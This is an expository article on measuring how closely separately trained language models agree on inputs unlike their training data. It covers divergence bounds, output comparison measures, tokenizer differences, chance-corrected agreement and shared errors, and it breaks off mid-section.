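# Measuring agreement between language models on inputs unlike their training data

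## What it means for an input to lie outside the training data

Agreement between language models is the degree to which two separately trained models respond alike to the same input. It is high on ordinary prose. *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments* (2022) compared which sentence nine models rated as more probable in random pairs of eight-word sentences from Reddit. The models agreed 84.5% of the time on average, and human judgments of the same pairs gave no evidence that any model differed from human readers.

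Such agreement is unsurprising, because all nine models had learned to predict human writing, and accurate predictions of the same thing resemble each other. There is much less reason to expect agreement on random characters, a garbled paragraph or a prompt that a search program assembled, because such text makes up a tiny part of models' training data. The way developers train models shows how quickly the reason to expect agreement weakens as an input becomes rarer.

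### Predicting the next token

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. A token is a unit of text, such as a common word, a piece of a rarer word, or a punctuation mark. A program called the tokenizer splits text into tokens and replaces each with its numeric id from a fixed vocabulary of roughly 50,000 to 200,000 entries.

Training adjusts a model's parameters to raise the probability it gives to the actual next token in a text. These adjustments reduce the loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, averaged over all positions and measured in nats. The loss at a single position is 0.69 nats if the model gave the actual next token a probability of one half, and 6.9 nats if the probability was one in a thousand.

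The training distribution is the probability distribution over text from which the training examples come. Nobody can write it down, but developers have a very large sample of it, made of web pages, books and code, and training often passes over each piece only once or a few times. Arora and Goyal (2023) note in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* that, for this reason, the loss on new text from the same source ends up almost equal to the loss on the training text. One can therefore treat the training loss as an average over the whole distribution.

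### What a low loss forces

Even a perfect predictor has a loss above zero, since several words could follow almost any sentence opening. Write p for the true probabilities of the next token and q for the model's. The entropy of p is the average loss of a predictor that uses p itself. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from p to q, written KL(p‖q), is the extra loss from using q where p is true. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. So, averaging over text:

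loss of the model = entropy of the text + average KL(p‖q)

The last term is the excess loss, which Arora and Goyal illustrate with an ambiguous pronoun. If a human reader is certain whom "they" refers to but a model splits its probability evenly between two candidates, the entropy is zero and all 0.69 nats of the model's loss are excess.

Now take two models, q₁ and q₂, each with an excess loss of at most ε. To compare them with each other one needs a measure that behaves like an ordinary distance, which KL divergence does not. Total variation distance (TV) does: it is the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one set of next tokens, and it runs from 0 to 1. Pinsker's inequality, which *Generalized Pinsker Inequality for Bregman Divergences of Negative Tsallis Entropies* (2026) treats as the classic bridge between the two measures, gives at each position

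TV(p, q₁) ≤ √(KL(p‖q₁) / 2)

The average of a square root never exceeds the square root of the average, so the average distance between q₁ and the truth is at most √(ε/2). The same holds for q₂. By the triangle inequality, the distance between the two models is at most the sum of their distances from the truth:

average TV(q₁, q₂) ≤ 2√(ε/2) = √(2ε)

With ε = 0.01 nats per token this comes to about 0.14.

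Real models probably do not reach an excess loss of 0.01, though the figure is hard to determine. Arora and Goyal point out that nobody can compute excess loss from a corpus alone, because the entropy of the text is unknown. Researchers estimate the entropy by extrapolating from the losses of increasingly large models, and their estimates vary. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication of the best-known such fit, arrived at 1.89 with every experiment included, while the original had 1.693. That gap is about twenty times the ε of the example. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, estimate the floor for web text from August 2026 at 0.317 nats per byte, with a range of 0.260 to 0.334. The best model they measured, DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base, had a loss of 0.334, so its excess is about 0.016 nats per byte on the central estimate. If a token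 covers four bytes, a common rule of thumb for English, that makes 0.066 nats per token, and the bound on the average distance between two such models rises to 0.36. For two models at the level of Qwen2.5-72B, an older model with a loss of 0.395, the same calculation gives a bound of 0.79, which guarantees almost nothing. Two models may be much closer than the bound requires, but only a measurement can show it.

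### Where the guarantee runs out

The bound concerns an average over text, and an average can hide a great deal. Take any region of inputs that has total probability δ under the training distribution. KL divergence is never negative, so the region cannot contribute more than the whole excess loss:

δ × (average KL in the region) ≤ ε, hence average KL in the region ≤ ε/δ

For ε = 0.01 and δ = 10⁻¹² the limit is 10¹⁰ nats. This is useless as a limit, because even a model that ignored its input and spread its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens could never diverge from the true distribution by more than 11.5 nats. With ε = 0.01, a model could do that badly throughout any region with probability below about 1 in 1,150 and still meet its loss target.

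The limit comes sooner for agreement between two models. Inside the region, the bound on their average distance is √(2ε/δ), which exceeds 1, the largest possible distance, when δ is below 2ε. At ε = 0.01, the bound therefore guarantees no agreement on any kind of input that makes up less than 2% of the training distribution. Models may still agree there, but the cause would have to be something other than the loss, such as a shared architecture or a limit on how fast predictions can change between neighbouring inputs.

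This kind of disagreement also occurs within ordinary text. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compares copies of the small Pythia models (14 to 410 million parameters) that differed only in the random seed used for training. If the copies had fit the training distribution perfectly, their predictions would have been identical. Average loss fell steadily through training, but where the next token was rare, the copies' predictions differed more at the end of training than at the start. The agreement at the start is somewhat misleading, because untrained copies all give nearly equal probability to every token.

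### Why "support" is a loose word

In mathematics, the support of a distribution is the set of outcomes with non-zero probability. In *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026) apply this strictly to instructions, calling an instruction unsupported for a task if training never paired the two. Their example is "revert", which means "reply" in Indian English. The word may be common in a model's training text, where it mostly means "undo", but still be unsupported as an instruction to draft a reply. They stress that the training distribution does not by itself determine predictions outside its support. Two models could fit that distribution perfectly and differ in any way outside it.

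Few short strings lie outside the training data in the strict sense of having a probability of exactly zero, because web pages contain typos, word puzzles, badly scanned books, log files, images encoded as long runs of letters, and hashes, the random-looking strings used to identify files. Tong and colleagues allow for this by calling an instruction "effectively unsupported" if it occurs too rarely for a model to learn from it. In practice, the training support means the inputs common enough to influence the loss, and an off-distribution input is one so improbable that it barely affects the average training loss.

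Whether an input lies outside the training data depends on how probable that whole kind of input is, not on whether the exact text is new, because a model can carry patterns from one member of the kind to another. Almost every long sentence in a newspaper is new. The password-like string "vR7#kq2LwZ9p" has very likely never been typed before either, but strings like it appear in configuration files and leaked password lists. A good predictor of web text will reflect the little there is to learn about them, which is that another letter, digit or symbol probably follows and none is much likelier than the rest.

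A shuffled sentence ("on sat mat the cat the") is rare in training data but not absent, since language exercises ask pupils to unscramble such sentences and lists of search keywords look similar. Far fewer texts resemble a whole shuffled page. Invented words are less unusual than they seem. In "the florby snibs grathed past the well", the grammar and word endings are ordinary English, the tokenizer can split "florby" into familiar fragments, and novels and brand names often introduce new words. Readable inputs can also be unlike the training data. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives the example of asking whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier, which may be unlikely in training data and may therefore draw wrong answers from some models.

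Token ids drawn uniformly at random lie furthest from the training data. Every vocabulary entry is equally likely at every position, so a Thai syllable may follow a scrap of computer code, and twenty draws from 100,000 entries can produce 10¹⁰⁰ different sequences. Liu, Li and colleagues (2024) observe that most possible token sequences are of this random sort. In *Model-diff*, their method for comparing two models across a very large input space, they consider only sequences on which a model has a low loss, as a proxy for text that people can understand. Random token ids can also fall outside the support of the training data in the strict sense, because a tokenizer ordinarily splits a given text in only one way. If it turns "the" into a single token, training text never spells that word with the ids for "th" and "e". Any random draw whose text the tokenizer would have split differently therefore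 has a training probability of exactly zero.

Researchers can design a training set with a clear boundary. In *At the Edge of Understanding*, Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) remark that truly out-of-distribution data are hard to define for models with very large training sets. They therefore trained a small model of 25 million parameters, one character at a time, on simple stories written by GPT-4 that should contain no typos. Any misspelling then lay outside the support of the training data. They also trained a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features, and counted the features active on each story. The count rose almost linearly with the share of misspelt words, reaching nearly 30% above normal when every word had a typo. The model's internal activity thus changed gradually even though the boundary in the data was sharp. This result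 comes from one small model, but it is consistent with the practice of treating distance from the training data as a matter of degree.

### Three kinds of input and three questions

Researchers produce off-distribution inputs in three main ways. They draw characters or token IDs at random, they damage ordinary text with typos, shuffling or deletions, or they run a search program that changes a prompt until a model behaves in a chosen way.

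These differences affect what agreement can mean. A random string has no correct continuation for two models to agree on. Corrupted text has an original, which often determines a right answer, and the experimenter can increase the corruption from zero to find where agreement breaks down. A program selects searched prompts for their effect on a particular model, so they are not a sample of any wider population. The prompts don't need to look natural to have that effect. *Unnatural language processing* (2023) found that machine-generated prompts could produce more accurate answers even though the model itself gave them a lower probability.

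Agreement between models on any of these inputs can mean three things. One can compare the models' outputs, which are the probabilities they give to the next token. One can compare their activations, the numbers each model computes on the way to its output, to see whether inputs that lie close together in one model also lie close together in the other. Or one can take a prompt made for one model and try it on another.

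Two models can make nearly the same predictions and still have different activations. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) studies models that choose a token by comparing a final internal vector with one stored vector per token, as GPT-style models do. If two such models make exactly the same predictions on every input, then under a mild condition an invertible linear map turns one model's final vectors into the other's. Such a map need not exist if the predictions are only almost the same. Nielsen and colleagues construct pairs of models that arrange their inputs differently, then lengthen the stored token vectors so that both models put nearly all their probability on the same token. The KL divergence between the models shrinks towards zero, but their internal vectors don't change and no linear map relates them.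 The researchers also found substantial differences in representation between trained image classifiers of similar accuracy.

Transfer, where a prompt that affects one model has the same effect on another, is also separate from overall agreement. Two models might match closely on nearly all random strings but differ on a prompt that a search selected for its effect on one of them. Conversely, a prompt might trigger the same behaviour in two models whose probabilities otherwise have little in common.

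### The convergence hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, propose that neural networks with different training data and objectives, even some trained on images and others on text, are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality", and more so as they grow. Two good predictors of the same text must give similar outputs on it, so their agreement there is weak evidence for this hypothesis. Agreement that the loss does not force needs another cause, which could be a shared representation. Huh and colleagues accept that models can compute the same mapping on training data with different internals, but suggest that a bias towards simple solutions makes the internals similar too. Architecture is a rival explanation. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found that untrained models had more similar activations than trained ones, 0.864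 against 0.612 on a standard similarity score. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that part of the reported convergence disappears after a correction for chance.

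## Comparing what two models output

Given an input, a language model assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary, so comparing two models' outputs means comparing two long lists of probabilities. Every measure captures some features of the lists and ignores others. The choice of measure matters especially on inputs unlike the models' training data, where a model may spread its probability almost evenly or ignore its input. In both cases, the same two models can agree by one common measure and disagree by another.

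### Measures at a single position

Top-1 agreement is the share of inputs on which two models give their highest probability to the same token. Over n inputs x,

top-1 agreement = (1/n) × number of inputs where argmax q₁(t | x) = argmax q₂(t | x)

where argmax stands for the token t with the highest probability. The measure needs only each model's favourite token, and it reads as a percentage. It ignores how strongly a model favours that token: a model that is 99% sure and one that is 5% sure count as agreeing. It also takes no account of the agreement that chance alone would produce, for which kappa is the usual correction.

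KL divergence, so far used for a model's distance from the truth, also works between two models:

KL(q₁‖q₂) = Σ q₁(t) ln[q₁(t) / q₂(t)]

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary and weights each token by its probability under q₁, so swapping the models usually changes the result. KL divergence has no upper limit, and a single token can dominate it. If q₁ gives a token a probability of 0.1, lowering q₂'s probability for it from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁹ adds 1.4 nats, although q₂ would almost never produce the token in either case.

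Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence avoids this by comparing each model with the average of the two, m = (q₁ + q₂)/2:

JS(q₁, q₂) = ½ KL(q₁‖m) + ½ KL(q₂‖m)

Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence is symmetric and runs from 0 to ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) uses it instead of KL for those properties and because it is numerically stable when two distributions barely overlap. However, JS barely changes whether q₂ gives a token a very low probability or one that is practically zero.

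The numerical value of either divergence is hard to interpret. Helcig, Kurtić and Alistarh (2026), in *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models*, propose measuring the probability that two distributions share, Σ min(q₁(t), q₂(t)), which equals one minus the total variation distance. This is also the highest rate at which two models could produce the same token if their random draws were coordinated. Models that draw independently match less often. For example, two models with the same distribution (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) share all their probability, but their independent draws match only 38% of the time.

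Two small examples, each with a vocabulary of three tokens, show how far the measures can diverge. In the first, the models swap their two leading tokens:

KL = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.3) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.2) = 0.255 − 0.153 + 0 ≈ 0.10

In the second, both models favour the same token, one of them much more strongly:

KL = 0.9 ln(0.9/0.4) + 2 × 0.05 ln(0.05/0.3) = 0.730 − 0.179 ≈ 0.55

| Model 1 | Model 2 | Same top token | KL(1‖2) | KL(2‖1) | JS | Shared probability |
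|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | (0.3, 0.5, 0.2) | no | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.80 |
| (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) | (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) | yes | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.50 |

Top-1 agreement is higher for the second pair, but the first pair is closer by every other measure. This happens more easily when the outputs are flatter, because tiny differences then decide which token ranks first. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021), which studies small "student" models trained to copy a "teacher", reports both top-1 agreement and KL. It warns that a student may match its teacher merely because both predict well, and checks for this by measuring agreement between the teacher and a student of a different teacher.

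### Correlating surprisal

The surprisal of a token is another name for the loss at its position. To compare two models, one records the surprisal of each actual next token in a text under both, s₁ and s₂, and computes Pearson's correlation over all positions:

r = covariance(s₁, s₂) / (standard deviation of s₁ × standard deviation of s₂)

Correlating two models' surprisals requires only one probability per position from each model, rather than probabilities for the whole vocabulary. The correlation ignores every token except the one that actually came next, as well as any constant gap or constant ratio between the two models' surprisals.

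In *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023) used correlation to compare five models with the GPT-2 architecture (124 million parameters each) that differed in random seed and in the order of their training data. On a million tokens of new text, the correlation between any two models stayed above 0.95 from about training step 1,000 on.

Fehlauer and colleagues object that such correlations can understate or overstate how similar two models' distributions are. Two untrained models have nearly even distributions that almost match, but their surprisals have a correlation close to zero because the little variation in them is noise. Correlation overstates the similarity of two unigram models, which predict each token from its overall frequency and ignore the context, when they differ only in temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens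 a distribution. Their surprisals correlate almost perfectly even though their distributions differ.

Changing the temperature to T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. The new surprisal is therefore the old one divided by T, plus a constant, and neither change affects Pearson's correlation, r. For example, halving the temperature of a unigram model with probabilities (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) gives roughly (0.91, 0.07, 0.02). The KL divergence from the first distribution to the second is 0.19 nats, but r between their surprisals is exactly 1.

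Chang and colleagues' data contain a similar case. Their five models were most alike almost exactly when they mirrored token frequencies, around step 1,000. At that stage, 86.5% of the passages they generated contained the phrase "of the first". The correlation then fell as the models learned to use context, and rose again later. So two models can be very highly correlated while using almost no information from their input.

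Off-distribution inputs make both errors more likely. A random string offers little usable context, and a model that can't use it may spread its probability widely or fall back on token frequencies. Correlation would understate agreement in the first case and could greatly overstate it in the second. The "actual next token" in a random string is also a random draw, usually one to which any good model would assign a very low probability, so the correlation mostly compares how two models rank very unlikely tokens.

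KL and JS handle Fehlauer's two cases correctly, but a low divergence can also be misleading when neither model favors any particular token. In *Entropy, Disagreement, and the Limits of Foundation Models in Genomics*, Rochkoulets, Vrček and Šikić (2026) trained groups of five 90-million-parameter models on either English or DNA, with the models in each group differing only in their initial weights. They compared outputs using the square root of JS, which behaves like an ordinary distance. The DNA models seemed to agree as well as the English ones because they gave roughly the same probability to every token. When the researchers removed each model's least likely tokens and rescaled the remaining probabilities, the distance between DNA models grew, while the distance between English models barely changed.

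When two models both output flat distributions, their behaviour matches, and a measure of behaviour should reflect that, which correlation does not. But the match is very little evidence that the models have learned the same thing about an input. A divergence on unusual inputs is therefore hard to interpret without the entropy of each model's output, which shows whether the distributions match only because both are flat.

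### Models with different tokenizers

All the formulas so far assume that both models choose from the same list of tokens, but models from different developers seldom do. Fehlauer and colleagues name this as a limitation of their own measure, since token-level KL is undefined when the vocabularies differ. Differing vocabularies also affect the input, because the same token id stands for different text in different models. Anyone testing two such models on random strings therefore has to draw characters or bytes and let each tokenizer split the result.

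One solution is to convert each model's predictions to bytes. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a method that does this without retraining. For a prefix such as "hypot", the method finds every token sequence that spells it, including those whose last token runs past its end, and keeps only the sequences that the tokenizer could produce. It then groups these by the byte that follows "hypot" and adds up the probabilities in each group.

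Simply feeding in the prefix fails when the cut falls inside what would normally be a single token. OLMo2-1B, a small open model, gives " world" a probability of 0.03 after "Hello". After "Hello wor", it gives "ld" only 0.0005, because " world" was always one token in its training data. On English text cut at random points, naive next-character prediction had a loss of 6.94 bits per character, compared with 0.87 for the byte method and 0.85 for the original model predicting whole tokens. Corrupted text that breaks off mid-word could therefore make two models appear to disagree only because their tokenizers split it differently.

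Hayase and colleagues call the conversion exact except for the probability that a model assigns to token sequences its tokenizer would never produce. That probability may not stay small on unusual inputs, so it needs checking in each case. Byte-level scores are also not directly comparable to token-level ones. Top-1 agreement tends to be higher over bytes because, for example, a model that predicts "cat" and one that predicts "car" disagree on the next token but agree on the next byte.

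A coarser method scores whole texts. *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* (2025) computed the log-probability that each of 1,018 models gave to each of 10,000 text fragments, averaging 972 bytes. If ℓ₁(x) and ℓ₂(x) are the log-probabilities of text x under two models, then

2 KL(q₁, q₂) ≈ variance over texts of [ℓ₁(x) − ℓ₂(x)]

Dividing by the average length gives a KL per byte, which does not depend on the tokenizer. Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*, used this to work out what typical values look like:

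| Pair of models | Median KL, bits per byte |
|---|---|
| Same model, different training seed | 0.12 |
| Before and after fine-tuning | 0.40 |
| Same family, different size | 0.48 |
| Random pair of the same type | 0.95 |
| Random pair of any type | 2.2 |

These numbers are useful for ranking pairs of models, but the larger ones are doubtful as absolute values. The formula assumes that both models closely approximate the source of the texts. A KL of 2.2 bits per byte is three times the estimated entropy of those texts (0.71), which is hard to reconcile with that assumption. That KL corresponds to a log-probability difference that varies by only about 0.08 bits per byte from text to text.

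The assumption fails off distribution because no ordinary language model approximates a source of random strings. The preparation of the data also removes the cases of interest. Both groups of researchers clipped the lowest 2% of log-probabilities so that extreme values would not dominate. For comparisons within one family, Kishino and colleagues also dropped the 300 texts on which predictions jumped most between training checkpoints. The most erratic was a long, meaningless repetition of "028a28a0". This preparation is sensible for producing a stable map of models, but the resulting scale does not measure agreement on such inputs.

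The simplest way to avoid differences between tokenizers is to compare models on a fixed set of answers, such as A, B, C and D, or a pair of sentences. Fehlauer and colleagues used pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, dividing the probability of each sentence by the sum for the pair so that the two shares added up to one. This method works for any two models, but the division discards how likely the permitted answers were in the first place. A model that gives "A" 0.6 and "B" 0.3 ends up with the same shares as one that gives them 0.0006 and 0.0003 and would otherwise have replied that the question makes no sense. This matters for garbled questions because a model is likely to answer them with something outside the fixed set.

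### When an interface hides the probabilities

Many commercial models are available only through an interface that returns text, sometimes with the probabilities of the few most probable tokens. Those few tokens may be enough to compare models on ordinary inputs. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization* compared a model's next-token probabilities with and without hints about the user's identity. In the high-divergence cases the researchers inspected, 20 tokens out of vocabularies of 33,000 to 152,000 accounted for over 90% of the JS divergence. Helcig and colleagues also restrict their measures to the ten most probable tokens, because they consider language models' outputs sharply peaked.

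That reasoning does not apply to flat outputs. If a model spreads its probability evenly over 100,000 tokens, the top 20 hold only 0.02% of it, so the interface leaves out nearly everything a divergence would measure.

If an interface returns only text, one can still compute top-1 agreement, provided that random sampling can be switched off. Otherwise one has to repeat the prompt many times and count the replies. A hundred repetitions estimate a probability of one half with a standard error of five percentage points, but they miss a token with a probability of 0.001 about 90% of the time. The KL estimate is infinite whenever a token appears in the first model's replies but not in the second's. The estimate of shared probability stays finite but comes out too low. For example, with 100 replies each, two identical models that choose evenly among 1,000 tokens would appear to share about 9% of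 their probability instead of all of it. One cannot compute surprisal correlation, because the interface does not provide the probability that the model assigns to a text somebody else wrote.

### The inputs are part of the measure

Each of these quantities is an average over inputs, so the agreement between two models is undefined until the experimenter chooses the inputs and their weights. If two models have the same top token on 90% of newspaper sentences and 10% of random strings, an experimenter can get any figure between 10% and 90% by changing the proportion of sentences to strings.

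A fixed test set weights inputs by how often they occur in its source, so common kinds of text dominate and the result describes the training distribution or something near it. Liu and colleagues designed Model-diff to instead give equal weight to every token sequence on which a model's loss falls in a chosen low range, however rarely anyone would write it. The range excludes the lowest losses because the sequences there are just repetitions.

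The procedure starts with model A's sequences, those whose loss under A lies in the range. It computes the difference D = loss under A − loss under B for each sequence and counts how many sequences have each value of D. It then does the same for B's sequences. If the values of D cluster around zero in both sets, the models assign similar losses. The sequences with extreme values of D show what kinds of text the models treat differently. For example, GPT-2 medium assigned a higher loss than GPT-2 small to some database-like text.

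Nobody can list all the sequences, so Model-diff samples them. It starts from random tokens and changes them step by step to lower the loss. This favours low-loss sequences, so Model-diff reweights the samples to make each sequence in the range count equally. It then uses the sequences that fall in the range for both A and B to put the two models' counts on the same scale. Liu and colleagues tested the method on a toy problem with only 10⁸ possible inputs, strings of eight digits. They sorted each model's strings by whether the other model gave them a higher or a lower loss. This gave four groups, whose sampled counts were in the ratio 1 : 0.75 : 0.55 : 0.75. Full enumeration gave 1 : 0.72 : 0.56 : 0.73.

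Real models gave very different results. GPT-2 medium assigned a higher loss to 50 of GPT-2 small's 25-token sequences for every one to which it assigned a lower loss. For small's losses on medium's sequences, the ratio was 103 to 1. The first-generation Llama-7B and Llama2-7B were similarly lopsided, with ratios of 100 to 1 and 161 to 1.

Liu and colleagues call a lower loss from the other model "agreement", but these ratios are not agreement rates in the usual sense. Some of the imbalance comes from selection. The procedure picks sequences to which model A assigns high probability, many of them because of A's own quirks, so model B will tend to assign them lower probability even if it is just as good a model. But selection does not explain all of the imbalance. When the researchers compared GPT-2 small with a copy whose weights had a little noise added, the original gave a lower loss to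 almost all of the copy's sequences as well. The lopsided result therefore seems to require two models that differ by more than added noise.

The same choice of weighting arises for each kind of off-distribution input. Drawing token ids uniformly gives every sequence equal weight without elaborate sampling. Corrupted text has no natural weighting, and the agreement score depends on how heavily the experimenter corrupts it. Prompts found by search are like Model-diff's sequences, since one model's behaviour determines which inputs the other is tested on, so here too the results will probably differ depending on which model is used to choose the inputs.

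### From one token to a whole answer

People who use a model see whole answers, and small differences per token add up over an answer. By the chain rule, the KL divergence between two distributions over texts is the sum of the average divergences at each position. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) derives a limit from this on any test that looks at the next k tokens and guesses which of two models wrote them. If the average KL per token is d, the test's hit rate on one model's text can exceed its false alarms on the other's by at most

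√(k × d / 2)

With d = 0.01, this is 0.07 for one token and 0.71 for a hundred. Two models may be easy to distinguish given a paragraph of output, even if a single word isn't enough.

Answers diverge even faster when models generate greedily, always taking the most likely token, because an early difference changes the input for every later token. *Divergent Token Metrics* (Deiseroth, Meuer and colleagues, 2023) proves that two models can have almost equal average loss on a text and still differ at every step of greedy generation. With a two-token vocabulary, for example, probabilities of (0.501, 0.499) and (0.499, 0.501) differ by a KL of less than 0.00001 nats, but the most likely token is different. Such near-ties could be common on off-distribution inputs where the output probabilities are flat.

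Deiseroth and colleagues separate the first difference between two models from its consequences by having one model write an answer and then feeding that answer to the other, token by token. They record the position of the first token that the second model would not have chosen and the total number of such tokens. That number is at most the second model's total loss on the answer divided by ln 2, because any token other than the model's most probable one has a probability of at most one half. The loss can be high even if the second model would have chosen every token, because a model that spreads its probability over many tokens gives even its top choice a low probability.

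Helcig and colleagues applied the same technique to Qwen3-8B and a compressed version of it. Over 15 prompts, the two chose the same token at 6,407 of 6,531 positions, or 98.1%. If differences occurred independently at that rate, only about 15% of 100-token answers would match in full. The differences were in synonyms, punctuation and formatting, and did not change the facts. A low rate of identical answers is therefore weak evidence that two models disagree in substance, and comparing them token by token on a shared text is a fairer measure of their similarity.

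The same model can produce different outputs when run on different software. Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, ran identical weights with greedy decoding on the same hardware and changed only the software that executes the model. Differences in rounding and default settings were enough to change the output. In one case, the texts first differed at the twelfth token. In another, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model gave a different final answer to 27% of the questions in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. An experimenter who runs two models on different software could mistake a software effect of that size for a difference between the models.

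## Correcting agreement for chance and measuring shared errors

Two models can often give the same answer without responding to the input. Suppose an experimenter shows two models a long series of meaningless inputs and asks each to choose A, B, C or D every time. Each model picks A 70% of the time and each of the other letters 10% of the time, and the two pick the same letter on 60% of the inputs. Two models that both favor A would often agree even if they drew their letters at random, so 60% agreement is less remarkable than it may seem with four options. The rate of chance agreement depends on their answer preferences, meaning how frequently each model gives each answer over the whole set of inputs.

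### Kappa

If the two models chose independently, they would both pick A on 49% of inputs and would match on each other letter on 1%:

chance agreement = Σ share₁(c) × share₂(c) = 0.7² + 3 × 0.1² = 0.52

The sum runs over the possible answers c. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, divides the agreement above this level by the largest possible agreement above it:

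κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.60 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) ≈ 0.17

Kappa is 1 for models that always match, about 0 for independent ones, and negative for models that match less often than chance predicts.

An experimenter who assumed that all four letters were equally likely would put chance agreement at 0.25 and get (0.60 − 0.25) / 0.75 ≈ 0.47. Of the 35 percentage points above 0.25, 27 come from the models' shared bias toward A, and only 8 come from the models choosing the same letter on the same inputs more often than that bias would produce. The shared bias is a real similarity, but it isn't evidence that the models respond similarly to the content of a particular input, so it is best to report it separately. Real models can exceed a kappa of 0.17 on meaningless inputs. *Consensus is Not Verification* (Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) reports Cohen's kappas of up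 to 0.35 on random strings.

Distinguishing a small kappa from chance takes many inputs. With 50 inputs, two independent models with these preferences would score between about −0.18 and 0.18 in 95% of samples, so a kappa of 0.17 could easily be due to chance. With 1,000 inputs, the range shrinks to about ±0.04. Kappa is also sensitive to a few inputs when one answer dominates. If both models picked A 97% of the time, chance agreement would be 0.941, and an observed agreement of 0.95 would give a kappa of 0.15. On 1,000 inputs, that is only about nine more matches than expected by chance. If both models always picked A, kappa would be undefined because its formula would divide zero by zero.

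Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more than two models. For each input it takes the share of model pairs that agree. If three models answer A, A and B, for example, one pair in three agrees. It averages this share over inputs and applies the same formula as Cohen's kappa, but with a chance term that pools the answers of all models:

chance agreement = Σ (average share of answer c over all models)²

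In the worked example, Fleiss' chance term is also 0.52, because the two models have the same preferences. The two terms differ when the models' preferences differ. Suppose one model picks A 70% of the time, the other picks B 70% of the time, and each splits its remaining answers evenly among the other options. Cohen's chance term is then 0.16 and Fleiss' is 0.34. If the models match on 25% of inputs, Cohen's kappa is 0.11 and Fleiss' is −0.14. Fleiss' kappa is lower because it counts the difference in preference as disagreement, while Cohen's corrects for it. For a group of models with different favourite letters, the average of the pairwise Cohen's kappas is therefore a better measure of how similarly they respond to individual inputs.

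Different preferences also lower the maximum possible kappa. The model that favors A and the model that favors B can agree on at most 40% of inputs, so their Cohen's kappa cannot exceed 0.29.

### Errors in common

When inputs have right answers, as many garbled questions still do, two good models agree largely because both are right. Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *What if I ask in alia lingua?*, give an example with six questions and three possible answers. Both models answer the first five correctly and give different wrong answers to the sixth. Cohen's kappa is 0.71, even though the models never give the same wrong answer.

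One way to focus on mistakes is to record only whether each model was wrong. Let p₁ and p₂ be the two error rates, and let E₁ and E₂ be 1 on questions that the respective model gets wrong and 0 elsewhere. The product E₁E₂ is 1 only when both are wrong, so its average is the joint error rate. The covariance of E₁ and E₂ is the joint error rate minus p₁p₂. The correlation ρ is that covariance divided by the two standard deviations, which for a variable that is only ever 0 or 1 are √(p₁(1 − p₁)) and √(p₂(1 − p₂)). Rearranging gives

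joint error rate = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is what independent errors would produce, and the second is the excess.

Unequal error rates cap ρ, because the two models cannot both be wrong more often than the better one is wrong. If p₁ is the smaller rate, setting the joint error rate equal to p₁ gives

ρ_max = √(p₁(1 − p₂) / (p₂(1 − p₁)))

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) gives the example of two models with error rates of 5% and 10%. Both models err on 0.5% of inputs if their errors are independent, and on at most 5%. At that maximum, the weaker model repeats every mistake the better model makes, yet ρ is only 0.69. With error rates of 5% and 50%, the maximum ρ (ρ_max) falls to 0.23. A low ρ between a strong and a weak model may therefore reflect the gap in their accuracy. Gorbett and colleagues correct for this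 by also reporting ρ/ρ_max.

They applied the formula to 15 open models that judged whether claims were true. Both models in a pair accepted 30.2% of the false claims. Much of this came from a shared tendency to answer "yes". When the researchers raised the threshold for a "yes" so that each model accepted only as many claims as a classifier trained on its activations, the rate fell to 13.3%. Independent errors would have produced 9.3 points of that, and the correlation of 0.25 between errors added the other 4. A shared preference for one answer can therefore more than double the apparent shared error, even when every question has a right answer.

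Correlations of this size greatly reduce how much information a larger group provides. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, a 2026 study, tested nine models as judges and found an average correlation of 0.39 between two judges' errors. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items. If their errors had been independent, that would be expected on less than one item in the whole set. By a standard formula for correlated votes, 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), the panel provided about as much information as 2.2 independent judges.

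Error consistency applies the kappa formula to right and wrong instead of to the answers themselves. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced it to compare image classifiers with people. Observed agreement is the share of questions on which both are right or both are wrong. If a₁ and a₂ are the accuracies, the chance term is

chance agreement = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)

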